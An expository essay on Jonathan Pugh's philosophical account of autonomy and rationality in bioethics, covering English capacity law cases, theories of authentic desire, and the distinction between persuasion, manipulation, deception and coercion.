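# Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy and rationality as a basis for AI ethics

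## What problem is Pugh's theory of autonomy meant to solve?

Jonathan Pugh is a philosopher at the Uehiro Oxford Institute. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020), he tries to explain what it takes for a person to govern their own decisions, and what role rationality and freedom play.

Autonomy comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and personal autonomy is, broadly, self-government, or a person's capacity to decide and act on their own account. The best-known framework in medical ethics, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, has four basic principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In theory the four have equal standing, though the medical ethicist Raanan Gillon called autonomy "first among equals". Doctors should normally accept a patient's autonomous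 refusal of treatment, even when they think the refusal is bad for the patient. They have much less reason to accept a refusal that is not autonomous.

What Pugh calls the "standard view" of autonomous decisions also comes from Beauchamp and Childress. On this view a person acts autonomously if they act:

1. intentionally,
2. with understanding, and
3. without controlling influences that determine what they do.

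Few people dispute that autonomy requires intention and understanding. Pugh's complaint is that Beauchamp and Childress do not explain what harmful controlling influences have in common. They list coercion, manipulation, deception, and internal influences such as psychiatric disorder and addiction, and they treat rational persuasion as harmless. The common feature cannot simply be that the harmful ones determine action. The philosopher Rebecca Walker points out that love or a moral commitment can make an action almost unavoidable, and the action may still be no less the person's own.

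Pugh adapts an example from Harry Frankfurt about Jane, a drug addict who values her career and her family. She knows that drugs will destroy both, but keeps taking them while feeling that this is not what she really wants. Beauchamp and Childress can reply that addiction is on their list, but they still need a reason for putting it there, especially as other addicts may be content with their habit. The problem can also arise without illness. Walker describes a woman who feels a sudden urge to have cosmetic surgery, a practice she believes is immoral. Pugh's solution is an account of authenticity, based on rationality, that explains what makes a desire the person's own.

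### What the law says about irrational choices

Some theorists object that it is elitist to make rationality central to autonomy. Pugh also has to ask whether such a view is compatible with a patient's legal right to refuse treatment for any reason or none. English law supports more than one answer.

In July 1992 a woman known as Miss T, who was 34 weeks pregnant and in hospital with severe pneumonia, told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness. Miss T was not, though she kept some of the beliefs, and both times she raised the subject she had just been alone with her mother. Her condition then worsened until she could no longer speak for herself. When the case reached the Court of Appeal, as *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992), Lord Donaldson said that an adult with no mental incapacity has an absolute right to refuse treatment,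 whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". He mentioned one possible exception, a choice that might kill a viable foetus.

But Miss T's refusal did not bind her doctors. The trial judge had found her competent, but hospital staff had wrongly reassured her that there were alternatives to blood, and he concluded that her refusal did not extend to the emergency that followed. Lord Donaldson agreed that the transfusion was lawful. He thought the evidence would also have supported findings that pain, illness and narcotic drugs had left her unfit to make so grave a decision, and that her mother's influence had in any case invalidated it. So a refusal can be binding however bad the patient's reasons are, but only if the patient has the capacity to decide, the decision is really the patient's own, and it does not rest on a false assumption. These conditions concern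 how the patient came to the decision, not whether it was sensible.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court considered which risks doctors must disclose to patients. Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, and there was a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not warn her, following a policy of not warning such patients because they would then ask for caesareans. The baby was severely injured during the birth. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that it would probably matter to this particular patient. Lady Hale added that the same principles hold in England, and that a patient may choose according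 to her own values, whatever medical opinion says.

Pugh reads the "reasonable person" as an explicit appeal to rationality, which seems a little strong. The reasonable person is used to decide what the doctor must disclose, and patients remain free to make quite unreasonable decisions with that information. The other half of the test is based on the actual patient's concerns, however unusual.

The tension is plainer in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people in England and Wales who cannot make their own. Under the Act, nobody lacks capacity merely because they make an unwise decision, and the government's explanatory note refers to a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". But the Act also counts a person as unable to decide if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to "use or weigh" the relevant information, and weighing information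 seems much like reasoning.

Seven years after the Act, in *A Local Authority and E* (2012), usually called *Re E*, a Court of Protection judge had to apply that test to a woman who was starving. E was 32 and had studied to be a doctor. According to a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers (2012), she had severe anorexia, had eaten no solid food for over a year and had a body mass index of 11.3. Her parents and her care team had come to think that she should be allowed to die in comfort. Mr Justice Peter Jackson accepted that E could understand and retain the information and communicate her choice. But he found that she could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, because the need not to gain weight overpowered every other thought. Heavy sedation and physical weakness added to her incapacity. He ruled that feeding her, by force if necessary, was in her best interests, although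 her chance of recovery was only about 20%.

These authorities can be reconciled, because Lord Donaldson was talking about people who have capacity and the Act defines who they are. Pugh grants that there is no contradiction, but it is still hard to say who meets the definition. E let one consideration trump all the others, and so does a devout Jehovah's Witness who would rather die than accept blood. Lord Donaldson mentioned a Canadian Witness who carried a card refusing blood in any circumstances, and he took that refusal to cover the emergency she was in. If E could not weigh her reasons and the Canadian could, we need an account of what weighing is. There is also the moral question of whether patients ought to have whatever rights they now have to decide irrationally.

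### Too strict or too lax

Pugh thinks a theory of autonomy can demand too much or too little. Standards that are too demanding produce false negatives, where people lose authority over their own lives even though their decisions deserve respect, while lax standards produce false positives, where doctors honour a harmful choice that the patient did not really make autonomously. Beauchamp and Childress worry mostly about excessive demands, so they leave out any test of how people regard their own desires, and as a result have little to say about Jane's case.

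One could deal with the cases of Jane and E by requiring autonomous people to choose in line with certain values. Philosophers call theories of this kind substantive. Kant held one, since he thought that autonomy meant obeying a moral law that pure reason supplies. Some feminist philosophers hold another, because they doubt that a woman governs herself when she acts on values that an oppressive society has taught her, however warmly she endorses them. Pugh prefers a procedural theory, on which autonomy depends on how a person reached a decision and not on its content. John Stuart Mill's view supports him here, since Mill thought that a person's own way of living is best for them because it is their own. Pugh argues that if autonomy required the right values, it would become hard to distinguish from morality or well-being, and we could no longer say that people may differ about what is good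 and still govern themselves. He admits that this objection is not decisive. A substantive theorist will answer that the oppressive values were never the woman's own, and a procedural theorist then needs an account of what makes a value someone's own that can meet this reply.

### Deciding and acting, now and over a life

Pugh divides autonomy into two dimensions. The decisional dimension concerns how a person makes a decision, and it has a cognitive element (their beliefs and understanding) and a reflective element (their attitude towards the desire that motivates them). The practical dimension concerns whether they can act on the decision. It includes both negative freedom, the absence of forces that would stop them, and positive freedom, having the abilities they need. A patient who lucidly decides to go home but finds the ward locked has decisional autonomy but lacks practical autonomy.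 Many philosophers write as if autonomy had only the decisional dimension.

The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie would add a third dimension to autonomy, which is seeing oneself as having the authority to run one's own life. Pugh thinks this matters less in medicine, where consent procedures already grant patients that authority. He also thinks medicine can require less than the good range of options that writers on autonomy as a social ideal often demand. A patient may have to choose between an invasive operation and certain death, and medical ethics still needs to ask whether that patient chose autonomously. Pugh warns that thresholds suited to medicine may not apply directly in other settings.

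Pugh also distinguishes local autonomy, which a person has over a particular decision, from global autonomy, which they have over their life as a whole. Gerald Dworkin accepted only the global sense, because he found it odd that somebody might move in and out of autonomy. Pugh disagrees, because a doctor may explain one procedure properly and the next one badly, so that the patient is autonomous in the first decision but not the second. He also holds that global autonomy is more than the sum of autonomous local decisions. Somebody who wants to be both a health fanatic and a gourmand, and who switches between the two every few days, may make each decision autonomously and still make no progress with either plan. Global autonomy requires long-term plans and enough stability to pursue them. The plans can change, provided the person is locally autonomous in changing them.

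### Four distinctions about rationality

If a Jehovah's Witness believes that accepting blood would forfeit eternal bliss, it makes sense for them to refuse a life-saving transfusion. Whether it is rational to hold that belief is a separate question. Pugh thinks that confusing such questions has done great damage in debates about autonomy, and he draws four distinctions to keep them clear. He takes much of this framework from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *On What Matters* and commented extensively on Pugh's drafts.

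Theoretical rationality concerns what a person believes, and practical rationality concerns what they want and do. Alice believes, against overwhelming evidence, that smoking will improve her health, and so she wants to smoke. Her belief is irrational, but her desire is rational given that belief. Rosie rationally and correctly believes that smoking will damage her health, but she irrationally wants to smoke for that very reason. Whether a desire is rational depends on whether the content of the belief behind it, if true, would give the person a reason to want the thing. As both cases show, it doesn't depend on whether the belief itself is rational. An irrational belief can also be true, as when a man has a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and she happens to be.

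**Real and apparent reasons.** Suppose you fill a glass from the kitchen tap to quench your thirst, not knowing that the liquid is acid. You have an apparent reason to drink it, which would be a real reason if the liquid were water, as you believe. You also have a real reason not to drink it, because real reasons depend on the facts, whatever you believe. For Pugh, the practical rationality of autonomous decisions depends on apparent reasons. People nearly always decide with incomplete information, so a theory that required them to follow their real reasons would demand far too much.

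Subjectivists hold that reasons come ultimately from desires. If all I want is to count the blades of grass on my lawn every day, then I have a reason to count them. An objectivist asks whether anything about counting grass, such as the pleasure I take in it, makes it worth doing. Parfit's chief argument for objectivism is that someone who has no desire to avoid future agony, even after ideal deliberation, still has a reason to avoid it, and that subjectivists cannot explain why. Subjectivists doubt that anyone can say what makes agony worth avoiding without appealing to desires.

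The dispute affects how we judge some cases of anorexia. Some patients know that they are dangerously thin and want above all to stay that way, and a subjectivist seems bound to call their refusal of food practically rational. On the objectivist view, whether the refusal is rational depends on whether the patient believes that something about low weight makes it worth having. A patient might believe this, so the objectivist view does not automatically count the refusal as irrational.

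Pugh sides with Parfit but refers readers to Parfit's arguments rather than trying to settle the debate himself. Parfit's conclusion is a large assumption, and it lets Pugh judge actions by asking what reasons a person would have if their beliefs were true. An act is rational if those reasons would be sufficient, and irrational if there would be overwhelmingly strong reasons against it. Pugh adds his own category, the arational, for things people do on a whim, without seeing anything in particular for or against them.

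Pleasure may be good for everybody, whether or not they want it. If so, everybody has an impersonal reason to seek it. Personal reasons differ between people. Ben, who enjoys ice cream, has a personal reason to eat some, while Chris, who has toothache, has a personal reason not to. Pugh insists that accepting impersonal goods does not commit anyone to a single ranking of them, and Parfit held that truths about the relative strength of reasons are often very imprecise. If health always outranked the pleasure of a cigarette, no well-informed person could rationally choose to smoke, and a theory that tied autonomy to rationality would become the kind of substantive theory Pugh set out to avoid. Without such a ranking, rational people can give the same goods very different weights, and a smoker who understands the risks may simply care more about the pleasure.

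## When are a person's beliefs and desires their own?

In the second chapter of his book, Pugh explains what goes wrong for Jane, the addict who acts against her own values. Rebecca Walker had already argued that irrational choices are not autonomous, because they involve an error. Pugh thinks this explains too little, because people also make an error when they choose based on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false, yet those choices are often autonomous. His own argument is roughly as follows.

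1. To govern a decision, a person has to connect the options with what they value.
2. They can do this only if they have some true beliefs about the options and can fit those beliefs together with the rest of what they know.
3. Irrational beliefs about information that matters to the decision tend to leave a person without those true beliefs, or unable to fit them together. So such beliefs rule out autonomy over the decision.
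4. The desire that moves the person must also have the authority to speak for them. Wanting to have the desire is not enough, because this further want may be just as blind.
5. A preference has that authority if it rests on the person's beliefs about what is good and fits the rest of their character. Such preferences last, have reasons behind them, and make up much of who the person is.
6. So a decision is autonomous only if the person has no irrational beliefs about what matters to it, and a preference of this kind supports the desire behind it.

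These are minimum conditions, and Pugh adds a separate one that excludes controlling influences such as deception and coercion.

### Which beliefs have to be rational

A man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile has hardly agreed to a vasectomy. Pugh calls the missing belief "decisionally necessary", meaning that nobody could decide autonomously about the operation without it. Such a belief must be true, not just reasonable. Pugh does not require all beliefs to be true, since nobody can be certain how an operation will turn out.

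Knowing the relevant facts may not be enough to decide autonomously. Walker describes Maureen, who has HIV and knows that medication would greatly improve her chances of survival. She refuses it because she thinks that either she will die in the next ten years or she won't, so the odds have nothing to do with her. Her bad reasoning stops her from applying what she knows to herself. Pugh therefore requires that people have no irrational beliefs about information that is material to the decision, roughly information that gives them considerable reasons for or against an option. Because the requirement covers only material information, a patient with absurd views about the moon landings can still decide autonomously about treatment for a hernia.

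Pugh defends this requirement by pointing out that rational thinking helps people form true beliefs, see how one fact bears on another, and get what they want. But this supports a slightly weaker condition than the one he adopts. If irrationality is bad because it tends to damage a person's understanding, then an irrational belief should be harmless when it is true and leaves the rest of their understanding intact. Pugh replies that delusions can damage a person's wider understanding even when they are true. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they always do.

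### Why endorsing a desire is not enough

Jane's beliefs about drugs are rational, so the fault must lie in her desire. Harry Frankfurt explained this by arguing that people have desires about their desires. Jane has an urge to take drugs and a desire to abstain, and she wants the desire to abstain to determine what she does. The urge determines it instead, so her will is not free. Pugh contrasts her with Beatrice, an addict who embraces her craving and would bring it back if it faded. On Frankfurt's original account, Beatrice's desire is her own.

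Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account in the 1970s, and added that manipulation or similar influences must not have corrupted the person's reflection. He later put more emphasis on the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them.

Frankfurt has to explain why a desire about a desire should have any special authority. Either it needs the backing of a still higher desire, and so on without end, or everything rests on a desire that the person has never endorsed, which John Christman calls the ab initio problem. Frankfurt conceded that people can form these higher desires capriciously. Simply replacing them with values doesn't help, because people can feel alienated from their values too. David Velleman concluded that only a motive we can never step back from and criticise could play the part of the agent, and he eventually settled on the wish to make sense of oneself. Pugh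 doubts that everybody has this wish and sees no need for a single motive that is beyond criticism.

Pugh adapts a coherence theory from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom. She defines a "preference" as a desire to be moved to act by some other desire, and people form preferences based on what they think is good. A person's preferences, together with the propositions they accept as true, make up their "character system". A preference has authority if, judged by that system, it is more valuable than its competitors, or if it ties with them with the help of a further desire that neutralises the competition. The parts of the system support one another, so none has to be the foundation. People can change their characters bit by bit, like sailors rebuilding a raft at sea, but replacing everything at once would break the continuity of the person.

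In Pugh's modified version, a person's preference must endorse the desire that moves them, and it must rest on rational beliefs that, if true, would give them reason to want the thing. The preference must also cohere with the rest of their character, meaning that they have sufficient reason to keep it, given their competing preferences and their rational beliefs. Whims and compulsions both fail this test. Pugh's example of a whim is James, who is a healthy weight and wants to lose ten pounds but can't say why, and who would find on reflection that he didn't care about losing the weight.

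Pugh can therefore require more than Frankfurt did for Beatrice's craving to count as her own. Besides approving of it, she must see something good in taking drugs, and this must fit with the other things she cares about. That seems right, because approval for no reason is a poor sign of what a person really wants. But coherence is not enough, since other people might have planted all of her beliefs and desires.

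### One refusal, three ways

Pugh describes Isobel, a 60-year-old widow with pneumonia and no close friends. A short course of antibiotics should cure her, and she could then expect to live at least another ten years. She refuses, saying that she has had a good innings and is tired of life. Pugh thinks her doctors should ask why. If she is lonely, they should find out whether she has considered a befriending scheme and whether she is right about what such schemes are like. She might answer that she has tried one and disliked it, that her marriage was the centre of her life, and that she has long thought it better to die than to fill time.

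Isobel then meets every condition. She refuses the antibiotics intentionally, she knows that pneumonia may kill her and that they would probably save her, and she has no irrational beliefs about either. She thinks the years ahead would hold little of value, which would be a reason to forgo treatment if true. Her preference also fits what she has long cared about. Nobody has pressured or deceived her, and nothing stops her from acting on her decision. Her doctors should respect that decision, even if they think she is giving up good years.

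Suppose instead that Isobel shares Maureen's fatalism. She would like to live, but she thinks her fate is already settled and antibiotics can make no difference. This time she fails the belief condition. Her wish to avoid pointless treatment makes sense given her beliefs, but strictly speaking it fails too, because Pugh requires the beliefs behind a desire to be rational.

In another version of the case, Isobel's beliefs about pneumonia are fine, but her desire is different. She thinks she has every reason to take the antibiotics, but refuses them because she dreads swallowing pills, a dread she herself considers silly. Her own view of what is good doesn't support the desire that moves her, so she fails the practical condition, just as Jane does.

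### Objections to the coherence account

Pugh considers three objections, and he changes Ekstrom's theory in response to two of them. Ekstrom required people to have reasons for their preferences, but she let them accept whatever seemed true to them. A severely depressed man, for example, might want to die because he is convinced that he is worthless, and be unmoved by any evidence that others care about him. His desire fits his beliefs. Pugh therefore requires the beliefs to be rational too, including beliefs about value.

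This deals with the case, though it works best when the belief has some factual content, such as the belief that nobody cares. If the man believes only that his life is not worth living, Pugh would ask whether he can give any cogent reason for thinking so, or respond to reasons against it. Many healthy people would struggle to do that for their deepest values.

Ekstrom's theory also seems too strict about competing desires. If Jim decides, after much thought, that spending more time with his family would be slightly better than a career in medicine, but pursues the career anyway, it would be odd to deny that he does so autonomously. Pugh therefore requires only a sufficient reason, not the strongest one. People who cannot rank two options can autonomously choose either, as long as they have sufficient reason for the one they choose.

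The change is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with what Pugh says about a smoker called Jimmy, who agrees that he has stronger reasons to stop than to continue, yet continues. Pugh doubts that Jimmy is autonomous, because his action does not follow from his own judgement about what he ought to do, but the same is true of Jim's action. Presumably Jim still has sufficient reason to be a doctor while Jimmy lacks sufficient reason to smoke, but Jimmy's having stronger reasons to stop does not show that he lacks sufficient reason to smoke. Pugh needs to say how much worse an option can be, in the person's own judgement, before choosing it stops being autonomous.

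Suzy Killmister raises the problem of authentic alienation. For example, a patient with anorexia might regard her desire not to eat as irrational, but also think that it is part of her true self and that this gives her reason to act on it. Killmister thinks that such a person is autonomous in one way and not in another. Pugh replies that this depends on two assumptions: that a person's true self can include things she considers irrational, and that being true to such a self is good. If people create their true selves by acting on their values, the first assumption looks false. If the true self is a fixed essence that people discover, the first assumption may be true, but someone then has to explain why following that essence is good, and good enough to weigh against staying alive.

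On Pugh's view, a trait that a person does not value is not authentic. Many people would disagree, since they think of their bad temper or shyness as their own. Pugh can answer this objection only if "authentic" has the narrow meaning that a trait has authority over the person's decisions. A bad temper can belong to someone without having that authority.

### Is the theory elitist?

Christman worried that on a rationalist theory, governing oneself might become "indistinguishable from the idea of being, simply, smart". Pugh answers that rationality in his sense takes little intelligence. People need only pursue things because they believe they have reason to. A five-year-old can do this when she picks chocolate ice cream over coffee because she remembers which she liked, although she is not yet ready to decide how often to eat ice cream. People need not reflect consciously or set emotion aside.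 They don't reason their way into love, for example, but love gives them reasons that they come to endorse.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp object that if people had to identify consciously with their motives, many choices they make intentionally, with understanding and free from control would not count as autonomous. Pugh does not require conscious identification, but he accepts that his theory excludes many such choices, which he says were never autonomous. He agrees with Lord Donaldson that patients should be free to make decisions that seem irrational to others, but disagrees that this freedom extends to decisions with no rational basis at all. He adds that a lack of capacity does not by itself make it permissible to treat someone, because forced treatment can be harrowing and people who cannot decide for themselves may still have rights against interference with their bodies.

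For Pugh, decision-making capacity is the set of abilities a person needs to make a particular decision autonomously. On this view, to "use or weigh" information, in the words of the Mental Capacity Act, a patient must be able to work out how it bears on what they value and decide accordingly. His example is Andrea, who has severe depression. She can compare the effectiveness of several treatments, but she is convinced that everybody despises her and doesn't care what happens to her. Pugh thinks she would pass the Act's test as written but could not decide autonomously, because she cannot see herself as having any reason to pursue her own well-being.

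Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, also think capacity should include more than understanding and reasoning. But they think looking for distorted or incoherent values is a mistake, and they would treat valuing itself as an ability. This account fits Andrea's case well, and it may be safer for patients whose values are merely strange. It helps less with Jane's case, because she values plenty of things and acts against them.

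A more practical worry concerns paternalism. Doctors cannot observe whether a decision fits a patient's values, so they may judge by the decision itself and the diagnosis instead. The philosopher Camillia Kong argues that English courts already do something like this when they describe anorexia as a compulsion. Pugh takes the worry seriously. He thinks a surprising decision should be what the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan calls a "warning flag rather than a stop sign", and should lead doctors to ask how it relates to the patient's other beliefs and values. He grants that this takes time and that some patients would still wrongly lose the right to decide. But he thinks these drawbacks have to be set against the problems with the present position, in which some people who cannot decide autonomously count as having capacity, and courts can interpret "use or weigh" in widely different ways.

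Pugh's answer to the charge of elitism is convincing about what autonomy is, but less so about how doctors would find out who has it. He expects patients to justify their decisions with reasons and values, and articulate patients will do this better than frightened or quiet ones, whatever their actual reasons. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2017) goes further, arguing that theories of autonomy bring in so many assumptions that they give authority over medical decisions to the wrong people. It proposes relying instead on competence, with a standard that depends on risk.

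### Should riskier decisions require more capacity?

The idea that a more serious decision calls for greater capacity is popular. The Court of Appeal endorsed it in Miss T's case, and 22 of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* were in favour. Some psychiatrists also work this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor thought she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist concluded that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

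Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, argues against moving the threshold for decision-making capacity according to a decision's risk. In his example, Joe needs a safe operation that may save his life. On a sliding scale, Joe might have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it, even though he has to understand the same facts either way. Defenders of the scale compare such patients to a middling acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope only if there is a net. Pugh answers that walking a tightrope competently includes doing it safely, whereas people can autonomously make decisions that harm them.

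Thomas Douglas offers a subtler defence. He argues that Joe needs the same abilities whatever he decides, but that doctors should set a stricter test if he refuses, because he could die if they wrongly accept his refusal. Pugh replies that a stricter test also makes doctors more likely to overrule a patient who has capacity, and that this mistake also becomes worse as the stakes rise. He would keep the threshold fixed and look for better evidence when a decision is risky. Suppose that Elliot, who had agreed to live in a care home, breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he won't go back. They suspect he is depressed and confused. A psychiatrist might show that they are wrong, while his daughter might reveal that he is contradicting everything he has said before. Better evidence can therefore correct either kind of mistake. Gathering it takes time and may distress patients, so Pugh would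 not investigate every decision so thoroughly.

This is a better policy than the sliding scale, but a thorough investigation can still leave the evidence evenly balanced, and then doctors have to choose which mistake to risk. In *Risk And Capacity*, Shipsides, Martin and Ruck Keene (2025) argue that the Mental Capacity Act contains no sliding scale for abilities or evidence, but still lets assessors put more work into an assessment when the risk is greater. That sounds close to what Pugh wants.

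### Refusing blood and refusing food

Because the Act requires an impairment of the mind or brain, it is easier to find incapacity in a patient with anorexia than in a Jehovah's Witness. Pugh does not see how autonomy would justify this requirement, because if somebody is unable to weigh information, the cause makes no difference to whether they can decide autonomously. He instead looks for a difference between the two patients' beliefs and values.

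Jack, a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, is bleeding heavily after a car accident and refuses a transfusion because he thinks he would lose eternal life by accepting it. His desire is rational given that belief, so the problem is the belief. Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that such beliefs are irrational because people hold them regardless of the evidence and base them on an inconsistent reading of scripture. Savulescu and Momeyer would still not transfuse him by force.

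Pugh thinks Jack may still be autonomous, because faith is not always belief. A person cannot simply decide to believe something, but may be able to decide to live by an assumption for the sake of a religious life they value. Pugh compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The person must realise that the evidence does not warrant belief and have a practical reason for the commitment. If Jack followed none of the other rules of his religion, Pugh would doubt that his refusal expressed such a commitment.

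This protects fewer Witnesses than it seems to. Someone who knows that they are making a leap of faith can refuse blood autonomously, but someone who is certain, and whom no evidence could move, apparently cannot. It is strange that greater conviction should make a refusal less autonomous. It also becomes much harder to show that Jack's refusal is rational. It looked rational because he believed that eternal bliss was at stake. If he only assumes this, the value of living as a Witness has to outweigh the rest of his life, which perhaps it does.

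Some patients with anorexia believe that they are overweight when they are dangerously thin. Pugh thinks there is a strong case that they lack capacity, since their beliefs are false and irrational, and they have not adopted them as a matter of faith. By contrast, Keira, who is 43 and has been ill for years, knows that refusing food may kill her. One proposal is that she lacks capacity because her values are pathological. But doctors call them pathological because they are part of the definition of anorexia, which has no bearing on whether she can hold them autonomously. The Act's code of practice mentions a compulsion not to eat that is too strong to ignore. Pugh replies that a perfectly rational person can also be unable to ignore something. His example is Sue, who has one mild headache a year and can't ignore the risk of brain surgery with a 90% death rate, so she turns it down.

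Jillian Craigie has suggested better evidence. Some people who recover from anorexia regret what they used to value, some patients report inner conflict about thinness, and there are signs that the illness impairs the emotions people use to make decisions. Pugh is sympathetic but gives regret little weight. A 20-year-old can autonomously get a tattoo they will hate at 50, and we need an independent reason to think the later judgement has more authority. A patient may also refuse food because she has had enough of an incurable illness and its treatment, rather than because she wants to be thin.

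A patient might still want above all to be thin, be able to explain why, and show no sign of conflict or distortion. Pugh could say that nobody can rationally rank thinness above survival, but he would then be judging the content of her values, which a procedural theory is supposed to avoid. He leans towards respecting her refusal, but admits that this needs more defence than he gives it. If he is right, the judge's finding that one thought overpowered all of E's others was not enough to show that she lacked capacity, although her sedation and physical weakness might still have shown it.

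## When does influence, human or artificial, take control of a choice?

A friend who praises a novel and someone who hypnotises you into reading it are both trying to change what you read, but only the hypnotist seems to threaten your autonomy. Pugh explains the difference using the conditions he has already set for beliefs and desires. An influence undermines your autonomy over a decision if it leaves you with irrational beliefs, or without a true belief that the decision requires. It also does so if it gives you a desire by bypassing your beliefs, so that you don't endorse the desire or your endorsement doesn't fit the rest of your character.

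### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rational persuasion changes what people want by drawing their attention to reasons. The reasons can be factual, as when you tell a friend that the bridge ahead has a hole in it. They can also concern values, as when you ask a smoker whether she enjoys cigarettes or just smokes out of habit. Some medical ethicists think doctors should answer questions but never try to change what a patient values. Pugh replies that doctors cannot be neutral, because they have to choose which risks to mention and which treatments to propose. He also thinks they shouldn't try to be. If a patient refuses a life-saving injection because it will hurt a little, her doctor should argue with her. Doing so makes her think about her reasons, which can increase her autonomy even if she still refuses.

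Psychological manipulation acts on desires directly. For example, a doctor might tell a reluctant patient that all the other patients do what their doctor says. The remark gives the patient no reason to have the treatment, and it works only because people want to be good patients. But appeals to emotion are not always manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a woman who has embezzled money and gives it back when her father says he did not bring her up to steal. Pugh thinks shame helped her see how strong her reasons for returning it were.

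Informational manipulation acts on beliefs, usually by exploiting a bias. In an example Pugh takes from Julian Savulescu, 10% of lung cancer patients who have surgery die from it almost immediately, while radiotherapy kills none. After five years, however, 66% of the surgery patients have died, compared with 78% of the radiotherapy patients. Many more patients choose surgery when doctors present the figures as chances of living than as chances of dying. A patient whose choice depends on the wording is inconsistent, because both wordings describe the same odds.

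It can be hard to tell manipulation from help. In one study, researchers gave elderly people a written description of advanced dementia and also showed some of them a two-minute video. Of those who saw the video, 86% said they would want only comfort care in that state, compared with 64% of the rest. Some bioethicists see the video as a manipulative use of emotion. Pugh thinks it may simply have helped people understand what the condition is like, and the result is compatible with either explanation.

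Pugh defines deception as giving somebody a false belief or leaving them without a true belief that they need. The victim may be perfectly rational, since believing a liar is often reasonable. Pugh also includes omissions and honest mistakes. His example is Maurice, who has motor neurone disease. Maurice's doctor tells him only that he will get weaker and that staff will make him "as comfortable as possible", and Maurice concludes that his illness is not very serious. On Pugh's account, the doctor has deceived him, even without meaning to. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "deception", but the false belief impairs Maurice's decisions in the same way whatever the doctor intended.

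### Does it matter who is in control?

Pugh accepts that intentional interference is worse in one respect. He compares a person to a ship's captain, who can lose control because she is lost, because nobody is holding the wheel, or because a usurper has seized it. A usurper takes away what Pugh calls interpersonal voluntariness, or freedom from domination, which means that the person herself, and not somebody else, controls her decision. Psychiatric illness can destroy a person's autonomy without anybody dominating them. A manipulator or liar dominates somebody only if they succeed in damaging that person's beliefs or desires.

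Coercion differs because it leaves the victim's understanding and reasoning intact. When Terry hands his wallet to an armed thief, he understands the situation and has an excellent reason to comply. Pugh therefore attributes his loss of autonomy entirely to the thief's domination of him. Similarly, a patient can consent to a drug that causes hair loss in order to avoid a painful illness, but a healthy man who takes it because somebody threatens him with similar pain does not validly consent, although he faces much the same choice. A threat affects every option the victim has, including refusal, while an ordinary offer leaves people free to carry on as before, so a payment is not coercive merely because it is large. An offer can be coercive if the person making it also created the recipient's desperate situation, as when a slave owner offers to skip a slave's daily beating in return for a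 favour.

### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Pugh thinks people can autonomously hold a desire that somebody else planted. If subliminal advertising made you want to give to charity, you might resent the advertiser but decide on reflection that giving is worthwhile, and the desire would then be autonomous. Covert manipulation tends to last longer than open manipulation because people don't reflect on changes in themselves that they haven't noticed.

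Alfred Mele gives a harder example, in which brainwashers secretly replace the values of Beth, an unproductive philosopher, with those of Ann, who works extremely hard. Beth now loves her work, and she approves of this when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her own mind and left her with values she cannot shed. Pugh objects that everybody acquires some values in this way in early childhood.

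John Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to hold it. Pugh answers with the example of Alex, who hears a well-researched speech by Ben, a man he detests, and changes his mind about a government policy. Alex hates that Ben convinced him, but Ben did it with good arguments, and the new opinion is still Alex's own.

Pugh concludes that Beth is autonomous too. Suppose she will be paralysed unless she has an operation that would probably lower her intelligence by the equivalent of five IQ points. The old Beth would have accepted the operation, but the new one cares only about philosophy and refuses. Pugh thinks she can refuse autonomously. In his view, the brainwashers did terrible harm to her identity, rather than her autonomy, by replacing one will with another.

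This is not convincing. Doctors might have to respect Beth's refusal simply because there is nobody else whose wishes could count. Pugh also holds that people's characters have authority partly because they are stable over time, and Beth's new character might be a day old. Moreover, his view implies that planting one alien desire can destroy somebody's autonomy but planting a complete and coherent set does not, so a manipulator could escape the charge of destroying autonomy by changing more of the person's desires.

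### Freedom and the modal test

People also need to be able to act on their decisions. For Pugh, this requires only that, at the point of action, they are free to pursue what they have chosen. If Harry has decided to stay in and look after Jane's dog, and she locks the door without his noticing, he loses the freedom to leave but little or no autonomy, because he can still do what he chose.

People's decisions depend on what they believe they can do. Everybody makes plans within limits, and this is usually harmless. But suppose Harry wants to go to the pub, hears Jane lock the door, and convinces himself that he wanted to stay in all along. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Harry now wants to stay only because he has no alternative, so on Pugh's account his desire is not autonomous. But a lack of options need not make a desire non-autonomous. A passenger who cannot leave a plane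 in mid-flight may still want to stay on it for good reasons.

Autonomous people can fail to reach their goals, so Pugh needs to distinguish bad luck from a lack of ability. He uses what he calls a modal test, in which we imagine situations only slightly different from the real one (nearby possible worlds). You have enough of an ability, such as intelligence, if you would reach your goal in at least one of these situations with the same level of it. If you would fail in all of them, you have too little of that ability to be practically autonomous.

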